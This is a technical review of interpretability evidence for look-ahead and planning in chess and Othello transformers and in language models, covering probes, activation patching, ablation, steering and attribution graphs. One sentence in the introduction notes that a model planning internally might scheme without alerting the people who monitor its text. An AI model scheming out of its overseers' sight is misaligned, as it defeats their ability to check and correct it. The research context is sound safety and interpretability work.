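# Evidence for planning-like computation in Othello and chess transformers and in language models

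## What planning inside a network means and how it can be tested

A language model outputs one word or piece of a word at a time, and a game-playing network outputs one move at a time. Researchers have asked whether such networks ever work out later words or moves before they output the current one. The networks might instead use a very large collection of heuristics, rules of thumb that map features of the current situation to an output without representing any future step. Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Some of these transformers play chess or Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs, and others write rhymes, sentences and computer code.

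Good play and fluent writing can't show whether a network plans, because learned heuristics could also produce them. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) describe both possibilities for chess in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Human players and hand-built chess programs look ahead, so a strong network may have learned to do so too. But a network could also learn that a knight move attacking two pieces at once is usually worth playing, and choose it from the arrangement of the pieces alone. Earlier studies found that residual networks, which include transformers, tend to add up the results of many shallow computations and improve their predictions gradually from layer to layer. That pattern fits the use of many heuristics quite well.

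The two explanations do not exclude each other. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) review work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the internal computations of neural networks. They argue that a network's training task reveals little about how the network performs it, and that memorised text, word-sequence statistics, shallow heuristics and more general mechanisms can operate side by side in one model. On that view, it makes more sense to ask which mechanism produces a given output in a given network than to ask whether language models plan in general.

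The question also covers only planning inside the network. It excludes the separate search program that chess engines usually combine with a network to try out moves, and the outline a language model may write before an essay. Nobody doubts that these visible kinds of planning occur. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use the term latent planning for planning that a model does not write out. They say it is worth studying for safety because a model that plans internally might scheme without alerting the people who monitor its text.

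### Inside a transformer

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position has a residual stream, a vector that every layer reads and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe this stream as a communication channel in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream does no computing itself, and at any depth it is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

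A layer has two parts. In the attention part, several attention heads work in parallel and move information from one position to another. From each stream a head computes three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. The match between the query at position i and the key at position j determines a weight A_ij, and the head then forms the weighted sum

r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

where v_j is the value at position j. It adds a transformed version of r_i to the stream at position i. In a sentence about water and mud, a head can in this way bring to the word "bank" the information that separates a riverbank from a lender. The other part of the layer, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works within a single position. It combines what the heads have brought in and adds associated information stored in its weights.

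After the last layer, the network turns the stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. It outputs one token, appends it to the text and runs again. Each run is called a forward pass. During training, developers feed the network large amounts of text and adjust its weights so that it gives more probability to the token that comes next. Because the training score counts only these predictions, the network will learn to represent a later word only if doing so improves a prediction somewhere, or as a by-product of something else that does. The number of layers also limits how long a chain of computation one pass can hold, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. A head in the third layer, for example, can read only what the first two layers have written at other positions.

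Most language models are causal, meaning that each position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. If such a model represents a word it has yet to write, the representation has to sit at a position before that word, and researchers can look for it there, for instance at the line break before the second line of a rhyme. Leela, the transformer inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, by contrast receives the whole board at once and treats the 64 squares as its positions. Information can flow from any square to any other. Because Leela outputs a probability for every legal move and doesn't continue a sequence, a future move has no later position of its own. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela might store a future move on the squares it involves, since the network computes the score of each present move from only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one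 it lands on.

Researchers trained OthelloGPT, a small transformer, to predict legal Othello moves. It works like a language model whose words are moves. Its input is the list of past moves rather than the board, so it needs some way to work out the current position from that list to tell which moves are legal. Leela doesn't need to do this because it receives the current position as input.

### State tracking, look-ahead, search and planning

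Writers often use "planning" to mean different things, and two examples help separate them. In a chess puzzle that Jenner and colleagues use, White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black must take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Each player's turn counts here as one move, so the rook makes the third move. The whole sequence is the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides the second example, a rhyme written by Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

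State tracking means representing the present situation from the inputs so far. A chess network that represents a white rook on d4 does this, and so does a language model that represents the sound at the end of "grab it" and the fact that a rhyme is due. State tracking doesn't involve representing future steps, and a network could track the state perfectly and then choose its output by heuristics.

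To look ahead, a network must represent a future move or word and use that representation to choose the present one. In the puzzle, Leela would have to represent the rook's arrival on h4 and give the knight move a higher probability because of it. In the couplet, the model would have to represent "rabbit" at the line break and use that representation to choose its next words. Look-ahead is a stronger claim than state tracking because it requires the network to represent something that has not happened yet and to use that representation.

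Search is look-ahead that compares several possible continuations before choosing. To search, a chess network would have to compare the knight line with lines that begin with other moves, and a language model would have to weigh "rabbit" against, say, "habit". A network might instead look ahead along only one promising line. Jenner and colleagues say they tested for look-ahead along one line and did not test whether Leela compares lines.

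Planning means selecting a future goal or step and shaping the steps before it so that it can be reached. In chess, this would mean choosing the mate on h4 as the target and giving up the knight because the forced capture makes that mate possible. In the couplet, it would mean settling on "rabbit" and then writing about hunger and starving so that a rabbit makes sense at the end. A search could evaluate several continuations, output the best next step and discard everything else, whereas planning requires the chosen end point to shape the steps leading to it. However, a network with only one candidate goal could still shape its earlier steps to suit it, and most published definitions of planning do not require comparing alternatives, so a finding of planning in that looser sense does not establish search.

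Definitions of planning vary a good deal. Hanna and Ameisen require an internal representation to cause the model both to output a particular token or concept more than one position later and to write a context that suits that token. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing the representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the word "is" would follow in any case, so the second condition fails. The second condition would hold in "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant" if a representation of "accountant" led the model to write "an" rather than "a".

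Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turn a similar idea into a procedure. They find an internal component that promotes a future token and suppress it at an earlier position. They count the process as planning only if the suppression changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the future token from the output. If the component matters only at the position just before the future token, they call the process improvisation. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, require less. They use "planning-compatible representation" where they can decode the coming rhyme unusually well, and "causally active planning site" where replacing the activation redirects the output towards another rhyme. Neither label depends on whether the middle of the line changes, so a model could have a planning site by Ma and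 Rui's standard and still fail Hanna and Ameisen's second condition.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen fact from a network's internal activations. The network itself stays fixed. In its simplest form, the linear probe, the classifier computes

softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the activation vector, W and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and the softmax function converts the results into probabilities. Researchers then measure its accuracy on examples it has not seen.

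High accuracy may come from the probe rather than the network, since a flexible enough classifier can memorise labels or do the computation itself. One control is to train the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Jenner and colleagues' probe for the square on which the 3rd move lands reached 92% accuracy on Leela and 15% on such a copy, so the result depends on something that Leela learned. However, this control does not rule out that the probe derives the future move from the present position, which a trained network also represents far better than a random one.

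As another control, Ma and Rui trained probes to predict tokens further and further ahead in ordinary text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a guess from word frequencies. In rhyming couplets, the rhyme word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, and probes at the line break predicted it much better than that. The rhyming task therefore reveals a signal that general text does not. But Ma and Rui caution that the line break may only collect information from the earlier rhyme word, without any later computation using it, and that quirks in the couplets used for training could inflate the accuracy.

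A probe that predicts a model's future tokens does not show that the model planned them. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but continuing the series requires no planning. Decoding information also does not show that the network uses it. Ma and Rui found that in several models the coming rhyme was easy to decode at the line break, but replacing the activation there had almost no effect on the rhyme.

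### Patching, ablation and steering

To find out what a network uses, researchers change something inside it and watch the output. In activation patching, they run the network on a "clean" input and on a "corrupted" version that differs in some detail, such as one added or missing chess piece. They then repeat the clean run, but replace one activation with its value from the corrupted run and let the rest of the pass continue as normal. If the output changes a lot, the replaced activation carried information about the difference between the two inputs, and the output depended on it.

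The choice of corrupted input affects what an experiment can show. If the two boards differ greatly, most activations will differ too, and a large effect will be weak evidence of look-ahead in particular. Jenner and colleagues generated many small changes to each board and kept those that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but barely affected a weaker version of the network. A detail that matters only to the stronger network is more likely to involve sophisticated computation. Studies also measure different outcomes. A drop in the probability of the correct move shows that the intervention removed information the network needed. Ma and Rui count how often the output shifts to the rhyme of the corrupted input, which gives more evidence about what that information was.

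Studies of chess networks often report the effect of an intervention as a log-odds reduction. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct output, then

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

and the reduction is the log-odds before the intervention minus the log-odds after it. Suppose p starts at 50%. The odds are even, and ln(1) = 0. A reduction of 1.5 brings the log-odds to −1.5, and converting back gives p = 1 / (1 + e^1.5) = 1 / 5.48, or about 18%. A larger reduction means that the output depends more heavily on the component in question. But the same reduction of 1.5 takes a probability of 99% only down to about 96%, so an average reduction over many positions does not translate into one fixed loss of probability.

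Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero. Damage of any sort can make a network worse, so a convincing ablation needs a comparison with equally large damage elsewhere. Jenner and colleagues compared their targeted ablations in Leela with control ablations on random squares and in attention heads tied to other types of piece. The control ablations did little harm. Hanna and Ameisen ablated randomly chosen components of language models for the same purpose, and this sometimes hurt performance.

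A missing effect is also hard to interpret, because several components may carry the same information. Ma and Rui found that patching attention heads one at a time in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, made no measurable difference, but patching five of them together changed the rhyme in nearly half of the samples.

Steering adds a chosen direction to a network's activations, or subtracts it, to change what the network represents. If h is the activation and v the direction, the experimenter replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Beckmann and Queloz describe an example from Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model. Researchers found a direction that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and held it at ten times its usual maximum. When a user asked the model about its own physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. The direction clearly affected the model's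 answers, but the example also shows that strong steering can push a model far from its normal behaviour.

Nainani and colleagues encountered this problem in computer code. In one task they steered against the future word "for". The word disappeared from the output, as their definition of planning requires, but the model produced a broken fragment that would not run. "For" was also already in the prompt, so the model might have been copying it. The researchers label such cases "can't say" and leave them out of their counts.

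### Sparse features and attribution graphs

Probing and patching work best when the researcher already has a guess about what to look for and where. Looking at individual neurons seldom provides one, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by giving them overlapping directions. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network to account for the activations with only a few active units at a time. One type, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs a layer's activations, and another, the transcoder, predicts an MLP's output from its input. The directions these networks find are called sparse features. People can often interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and listing the words it makes more likely.

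These labels may be unreliable. Beckmann and Queloz note that researchers still debate whether sparse autoencoders recover the features a model uses. Some features fail to generalise to new data, some merge or split concepts in odd ways, and some may be statistical artefacts. If a feature is labelled "rabbit", researchers need to intervene on it to show that it affects the model's behaviour as the label predicts.

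Attribution graphs connect features into a proposed chain of steps. *Circuit Tracing* introduced the method on an 18-layer language model, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model in which 30 million sparse features replace the MLP neurons. For a given prompt, they traced how strongly each feature raised or lowered other features and the final output, then pruned the weak connections. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. To check this, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, and the output changed to Sacramento. The graph also contained a shortcut alongside the two-step route, a small instance of the coexistence Beckmann and Queloz describe.

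The replacement model is imperfect, and it uses the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat its graphs as sources of hypotheses, which they test by intervening in the original model. They report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say their published cases are a biased sample of successes. These cases can show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is.

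### Five tests

Five tests separate the claims that studies in this area make:

1. Researchers can decode the future step before the network outputs it. This shows that information about the step is present, and on its own it is compatible with heuristics or with a series as predictable as 0, 2, 4, 6.
2. The output depends on that representation. Patching, ablation or steering can show this, provided that comparable interventions elsewhere have smaller effects. Together with successful decoding, it supports look-ahead.
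3. The future step shapes the steps before it. The experimenter has to change the representation of the goal and then examine the intermediate words or moves as well as the last one.
4. The network compares alternatives. Two candidates that are active together do not suffice, since the network may never weigh one against the other. Suppressing "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku yielded a line that fits "habit", so a second candidate was available, but that alone does not reveal how the model chose between them.
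5. The effect holds on ordinary inputs. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it failed, because those were the likeliest to need look-ahead, and they do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

Decoding studies test whether information is present, while intervention studies can also test for dependence, shaping and, with a suitable design, comparison. Studies that run the same experiment on many models can show whether an effect grows with size or appears in only one model family. They provide weaker evidence about causes, because models from different developers differ in architecture, scale and training data at the same time. Experiments that control training can vary one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so they can test whether a network computes something for later use because training rewarded it. Each variant requires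 a new training run, which makes small networks more practical, and separate evidence is needed to show whether a result carries over to large ones.

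## Decoding the board in Othello and chess sequence models

OthelloGPT has to infer the current board from a list of past moves, and the rules of Othello make this hard. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player who has no such move passes. The list of moves shows where each disc was placed but not its current colour, which may have changed several times.

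### OthelloGPT's training, probes and board edits

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained two versions of OthelloGPT, each with eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square a player can fill, and the training data includes no description of the grid they form. One version learned from 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. The other used about 140,000 games between human players, many of them championship games, with a fifth set aside for validation.

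On games outside the training data, the top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random play, 5.17% for the version trained on human games, and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the network had simply memorised games, Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves, and retrained the network. Testing included games with that opening, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

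They next trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes did better, but their error rate was at least 20% in every layer. Probes with one extra nonlinear layer reached error rates of 1.7% on the network trained on random play and 9.4% on the one trained on human games. On a network with random weights, the same nonlinear probes stayed at about 25%, hardly better than linear ones, so the extra power of the probe can't explain the result by itself.

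To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations at the latest move until the probe decoded a different state for one chosen square. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer because those layers otherwise restored information about the original board. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N highest-scoring moves, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position with the edits and 2.68 without them, judged against the same altered boards.

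Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach. On these boards, the edited network averaged 0.06 errors, against 2.59 without the edit. This result is the hardest to explain by memorised move sequences, because no sequence in the training data leads to such a board. The network's predictions evidently depend on something that works as a representation of the current board.

### Mine, yours and empty

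The linear probes had failed because of the labels they were trained to predict. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Accuracy rose from 90.9% in the earliest layer they probed to 99.6%, while linear probes for black, white and empty levelled off at about 75%.

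A short game shows why this coding suits the task. Here, letters name the rows from top to bottom and numbers name the columns. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White on D5 and E4. Suppose the players open with C5, C6, D6.

| Position | To move | D4 | D5 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | black, mine | white, yours | white, yours |
| After C5 | White | black, yours | black, yours | white, mine |
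| After C5, C6 | Black | black, mine | white, yours | white, yours |
| After C5, C6, D6 | White | black, yours | black, yours | white, mine |

All three moves flip the disc on D5. Black's C5 traps it against E5, White's C6 traps it against E4, and Black's D6 traps it against D4. None of these flips appears in the input, so the network has to infer them.

One pattern that makes C6 a legal move is that C6 is empty, D5 is "yours" and E4 is "mine". At the start, E4 is "yours", so the pattern is absent, and Black can't play C6. After Black plays C5, the pattern is present and White can play C6. The same detector works for both players. If the network classified discs as black or white instead, it would need one detector for White's turn, another with the colours reversed for Black's turn, and a way to choose between them. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) also note in *Linear Latent World Models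 in Simple Transformers* that legality depends only on which discs belong to the mover and which to the opponent.

The example also explains why linear probes for colour did badly. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. Then

colour = m × t

where +1 means black and −1 means white. If the network stores m along one direction, a linear probe can read it off. To report the colour, the probe would have to multiply m by t, and a linear probe can only add. A nonlinear probe can approximate the product. A probe that could tell filled squares from empty ones but had to guess the colours would score roughly 53% + 47%/2, or 76%, which is close to what the linear colour probes achieved.

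Once they had the right directions, Nanda and colleagues could edit the model's internal board by adding a vector to the residual stream at each layer. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per position, against 2.72 with no edit, and erasing a disc left 0.02, against 2.73. This simpler method worked at least as well as the earlier one, so "mine" and "yours" match the way the network uses the information.

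Nanda and colleagues also traced part of the computation. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about earlier moves to later positions in the sequence. Since each move fills a square that never becomes empty again, this almost settles which squares are empty, and a probe applied right after those heads could tell empty from filled squares with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to the mover's own past moves and others only to the opponent's. The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. When the researchers subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of those discs, the predictions shifted towards the board on which it had not flipped, and errors measured against that board fell from 1.69 to 0.49 per position.

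### Board state and player skill in a chess model

Random Othello games are artificial, and the same linear techniques had worked poorly on the OthelloGPT trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human data set was too small. He turned to chess, where billions of games are available, and trained two language models on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The models read game transcripts, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time and learn to predict the next character. One has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 50 million parameters.

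The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It scored 64%, and the smaller model 46%, against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, which plays at a rating of roughly 1300. In a sample of 100 games, every game no longer matched any game in the training data by the tenth turn, so the models were not replaying whole games from memory.

Karvonen followed Nanda and colleagues in training linear probes on "my" and "your" pieces. On the larger model, the probes identified the contents of each square, out of 13 possibilities, with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on a copy with random weights. To test whether the model also uses its internal board, he subtracted the direction for a piece it was about to move from its activations, leaving the transcript unchanged. He then checked whether the model's moves were legal on a board without that piece. With the edit, 92.0% were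 legal, compared with 40.5% without it. The edit was somewhat crude because it also blurred the model's representation of neighbouring pieces.

Human games, unlike random ones, have players of different strength, and a model can predict a person's next move better if it estimates how good that person is. Karvonen trained a probe on the model's activations in the middle of the game to separate players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on the random-weight copy.

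Karvonen then averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. In normal games, adding the resulting vector to the larger model raised its score against Stockfish only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it cut the score to 11.9%. Adding the vector helped far more in games that began with 20 random moves, raising the score from 16.7% to 43.2%. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as play by weak players, so the model had probably been imitating weak players, and the vector partly corrected this. A model trained to imitate can therefore be capable of better moves than it usually outputs.

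### What the board results imply for planning

The probes in these experiments read the current board, the latest flips and the strength of the players, and the edits change the current board or the estimated strength. The results show state tracking, with unusually good evidence that the network depends on the state it tracks. Li, Nanda, Karvonen and their colleagues did not test for a representation of a future move.

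The standard OthelloGPT is also a poor test case for look-ahead, because it is trained on games of random legal moves. If K moves are legal, the best possible prediction gives each of them a probability of 1/K, whatever happens afterwards. Working out which move leads to a win, or how the opponent would reply, would not improve the network's score. Training therefore encourages the network to represent the board but not to choose among future moves. Even a careful experiment that found no look-ahead in this network would tell us little about networks whose predictions would improve with it.

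An Othello transformer trained on skilled play, or trained to win, would make a fairer test. There appears to be no published look-ahead test of such a network. Nainani and colleagues reviewed work on learned look-ahead in games in August 2025 and named Leela and a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, but no Othello model. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) cites the OthelloGPT papers but studies look-ahead in chess.

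The nearest existing evidence comes from Li and colleagues' version trained on human games. They edited the network's internal board one square at a time and measured how much each edit lowered the probability of its preferred move. In the version trained on random play, almost all the squares that mattered were those that made the move legal, but in the version trained on human games, many others mattered too. We would expect this if the network weighs strategic features of the whole board, but it doesn't show how the network does so. Either a rule of thumb about corners and edges or a calculation of the opponent's replies would produce this pattern, because the edits test only the current contents of the squares.

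Karvonen's chess models are better candidates for planning-like computation because they learned from people who were trying to win and presumably thought ahead. Predicting the moves a player had in mind might therefore help a model predict that player's next move. Karvonen's experiments don't settle whether the models do this.

### The heuristics account

The board edits show that OthelloGPT has an internal board, but not how the network computes it. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) favour the explanation that the network combines a great many local rules, rather than applying one compact procedure as a short computer program would. They describe a neuron near the start of the network that roughly follows this rule: if the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both filled, then shift the network's reading of B4, C4 and D4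 towards belonging to the player who just moved. The rule is often right, but the neuron sometimes fires when one of the discs belongs to the other player, and later layers then correct the mistake. In many games the network's reading of a square goes back and forth from layer to layer, as one would expect if it combines many imperfect rules.

Later layers contain neurons that detect the patterns that make a move legal, such as an empty square next to one opposing disc with the mover's own disc beyond it. Lin and colleagues count 1,036 such patterns, between 15 and 18 for each square. They measured detection by F1 score, which combines the share of a neuron's detections that are correct with the share of actual cases it detects, and has a maximum of 1. In three of the later layers, neurons dedicated to a single move detected 75.2% of all patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. Ablating pattern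 neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and barely changed the probabilities of other moves. In the final layer, ablation raised the matching move's probability by about 15%, so those neurons seem to lower the probability of moves that earlier layers have raised too much.

Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played so far. This number helps predict legal moves because corner and edge squares are rarely legal early in the game and much more often legal towards the end. Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs of such shortcuts. From about move 30, the network often had the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Yet editing the board in these positions still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit, so the network apparently uses both the board and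 the shortcuts.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for rules systematically by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron. Each tree asks at most four yes-or-no questions in sequence about the contents of squares, the latest move and the latest flips. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced such neurons with the output of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, but removing the neurons sharply reduced its accuracy.

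A more precise test gave a weaker result. For each square, Singh and colleagues ablated the neurons tied to one pattern and compared positions where that pattern made the square legal with positions where a different pattern did. The probability the model gave the square fell by 0.057 in the first case and 0.031 in the second. The paper's abstract reports a 5–10 fold stronger effect, but that figure fits only the rarer cases, measured outside the centre of the board, in which the probability fell almost to zero. The model still predicted most of the moves after the ablation. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they are missing other mechanisms, and cite work by Maar (2025) on circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move and don't follow such local rules.

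The discussion beneath Lin and colleagues' post includes several good replies to the heuristics account. One commenter argued that any fast parallel computation looks like a collection of local checks when examined in detail. For example, a circuit can add two numbers exactly even though each of its parts performs only a trivial logical operation. On this view, we should ask whether the whole collection has a short description. The legality patterns clearly have one, since all 1,036 apply the same rule to different squares, directions and distances. This is much less clear for the neuron that responds to A4, because its rule is sometimes false. Lin and colleagues say they can't exclude a compact algorithm that operates alongside the rules.

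Another reply is that partial, probable information may be the best that any transformer of this size can work with. The obvious method, replaying the game move by move, takes up to 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers. It also can't save steps by reusing the finished board from the previous move, because that board becomes available only in a late layer, when the network has nearly finished processing the current move. Hazineh and colleagues found that linear board probes succeed even on a single-layer version of OthelloGPT, which fits this explanation because one layer can't replay a game.

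The two accounts are also partly compatible, because the pattern neurons detect arrangements of "mine", "yours" and "empty", and so are rules that operate on an internal board. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) defends a general position of this sort, the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. He argues that deep networks often capture real regularities in their subject, but spread this competence over fragments that are each reliable in a limited area, and seldom unify it in a few general principles.

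OthelloGPT matters to the wider question about planning mostly because it shows that the rival explanation, a large collection of local rules, can work. A modest transformer reaches almost perfect accuracy with the help of hundreds of neurons that each recognise a few local patterns. A strong chess network could in principle choose its moves in the same way. However, OthelloGPT uses its rules to determine which moves are legal now, which is much easier than finding a good move in a position where the obvious move loses.

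### How coherent the internal board is

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, question a common way of judging whether a network has learned a game, which is to measure how often its next move is legal. They prove that a network whose next-move predictions are perfectly accurate has recovered the rules completely, but a nearly perfect score guarantees very little. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, until every column is full. A model that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

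Vafa and colleagues' own tests look further ahead in the sequence. They count a continuation as accepted if the model gives each successive move more than some minimum probability. The sequence compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two move orders that lead to the same state. In Othello, the openings C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 produce identical boards, so a network with a coherent representation of the board should accept the same continuations after both. The sequence distinction test uses pairs that lead to different states. It takes the shortest continuations that are legal after one sequence and illegal after the other, and measures how many of them the model accepts after the first and rejects after the second.

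The researchers' main example is a transformer trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly every turn it predicts is possible, it usually finds the shortest route, and its activations appear to encode the taxi's location. Yet the street map implied by its outputs contains streets that could not exist, and its routes fail when the researchers add detours. So even when a probe can decode the current state, the model may not treat all the sequences that lead to that state consistently.

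For Othello, the result depends on the training games. According to the summary in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), a network trained on championship games accepts a move after one opening and rejects it after another that leads to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones makes most of its games invalid. The network trained on random games does not have these faults, perhaps because the two kinds of data reward learning different things. Most of the best-known OthelloGPT results come from the version trained on random games, so the criticism leaves them largely intact. It does affect the search for look-ahead, because championship games, where looking ahead would help predict the next move, have so far produced the less reliable board representation. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports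 board representations in seven other language models trained on the game.

Cao and colleagues also recently tested the version trained on random play by sampling 1,000 games from its predictions. Of these, 885 were legal from start to finish, which works out at about one illegal move in every 500 (0.2%). Li and colleagues found a much lower rate of 0.01%, partly because they considered only the model's top prediction, whereas sampling sometimes selects an unlikely move. In the sampled games, the risk of an illegal move grew as play went on.

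They then tested whether illegal moves can be detected from the network's activations. They replaced one move in a real game with an illegal one and trained linear probes on the activations at that move. The probes distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, and with 78% accuracy when they also had to classify the type of violation: a disc on an occupied square, a disc that traps nothing, or a move that only the opponent could have made. A detector that needs no labelled examples did worse. It uses the finding that activations tend to change less than usual from one move to the next around a violation. Given one legal and one illegal move, it ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and about 75% of the time when applied to sparse features.

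A network that looks ahead would need something like this knowledge of the rules to work out which replies are possible on a board that doesn't exist yet. Cao and colleagues tested only moves already in the input, and they did not change the activations to see whether the "illegal" directions affect what the network plays.

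## Decoding future text from language models' internal states

The Othello and chess probes decode the current board. Researchers have trained similar decoders on language models to predict text that the model has not yet written, from the token after next to story events several paragraphs away.

### Later tokens from a single state

GPT-J-6B, an open 28-layer model from 2021, continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". To output "New", the model needs the right information at the position of "in". *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the hidden state at such a position, meaning the residual stream after a given layer, also reveals later tokens, such as "York" and "City" in this example.

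The researchers tried two kinds of decoder. The first used linear models to map the hidden state either directly to a score for every token in the vocabulary or to the final-layer state that the model would reach at a later position. The second copied the hidden state from "in" to the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and let the model continue from there. If the model then produces "New York City", the transplanted state must have supplied it. In a more powerful version, they replaced the unrelated prompt with ten vectors trained to make the model produce the original continuation from the transplanted state.

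The test set was 1,000 positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each decoder, at its best layer, matched GPT-J's own later output.

| Decoder | 2nd token ahead | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant, trained prompt | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| Transplant, ordinary prompt | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Linear, to a final-layer state | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
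| Linear, to the vocabulary | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |

A baseline that used only the frequencies of token pairs scored 20.1% on the second token. The trained prompt was most accurate with states from the middle layers, whereas the next token is easiest to decode from the last layer. The prompt was also 95% accurate when GPT-J's confidence in its prediction was above 90%, but only 26% accurate when that confidence was below 30%.

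The transplant scores hold steady or even rise with distance, probably because Pal and colleagues added the tokens in between to the input before testing for a later token. When the decoder has to produce "City", for example, it has already received "New York", so "City" is a good guess whatever the transplanted state contains. The linear decoders don't receive the tokens in between, so they are a better guide to how quickly the information fades. Their accuracy falls by about half between the second token and the fourth.

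### Is the future only predictable from the text?

Readers can guess from "Madison Square Garden is located in" that the next words are "New York". So when a decoder finds "York" in the network's hidden state at "in", that state may represent only the arena. The decoder, trained on 100,000 examples, could have learned to associate this arena with New York. In that case, the network is only tracking state, and the future word is decodable only because the preceding text makes it likely.

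No experiment can remove this possibility by finding more information in the network than in the text. The network computes the hidden state h from the text so far, c, and it generates the future text F from c plus random sampling. The data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, then implies

I(h; F) ≤ I(c; F)

where I measures how much one variable reveals about another. A hidden state can never reveal more about the future than the preceding text does.

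A language model's internal computation can make information in the prompt much easier to extract. Suppose a prompt contains a long string of digits and asks whether 7 occurs an even number of times. The prompt determines the answer, but a simple classifier will have trouble extracting it from the text. If a simple probe could read "even" from the hidden state before the model had written out any counting, the network would already have done most of the counting internally. A good control therefore gives an equally simple predictor the same text in a form that does not come from the network under study. Another option is to choose a task, like counting, in which the answer takes several steps to work out.

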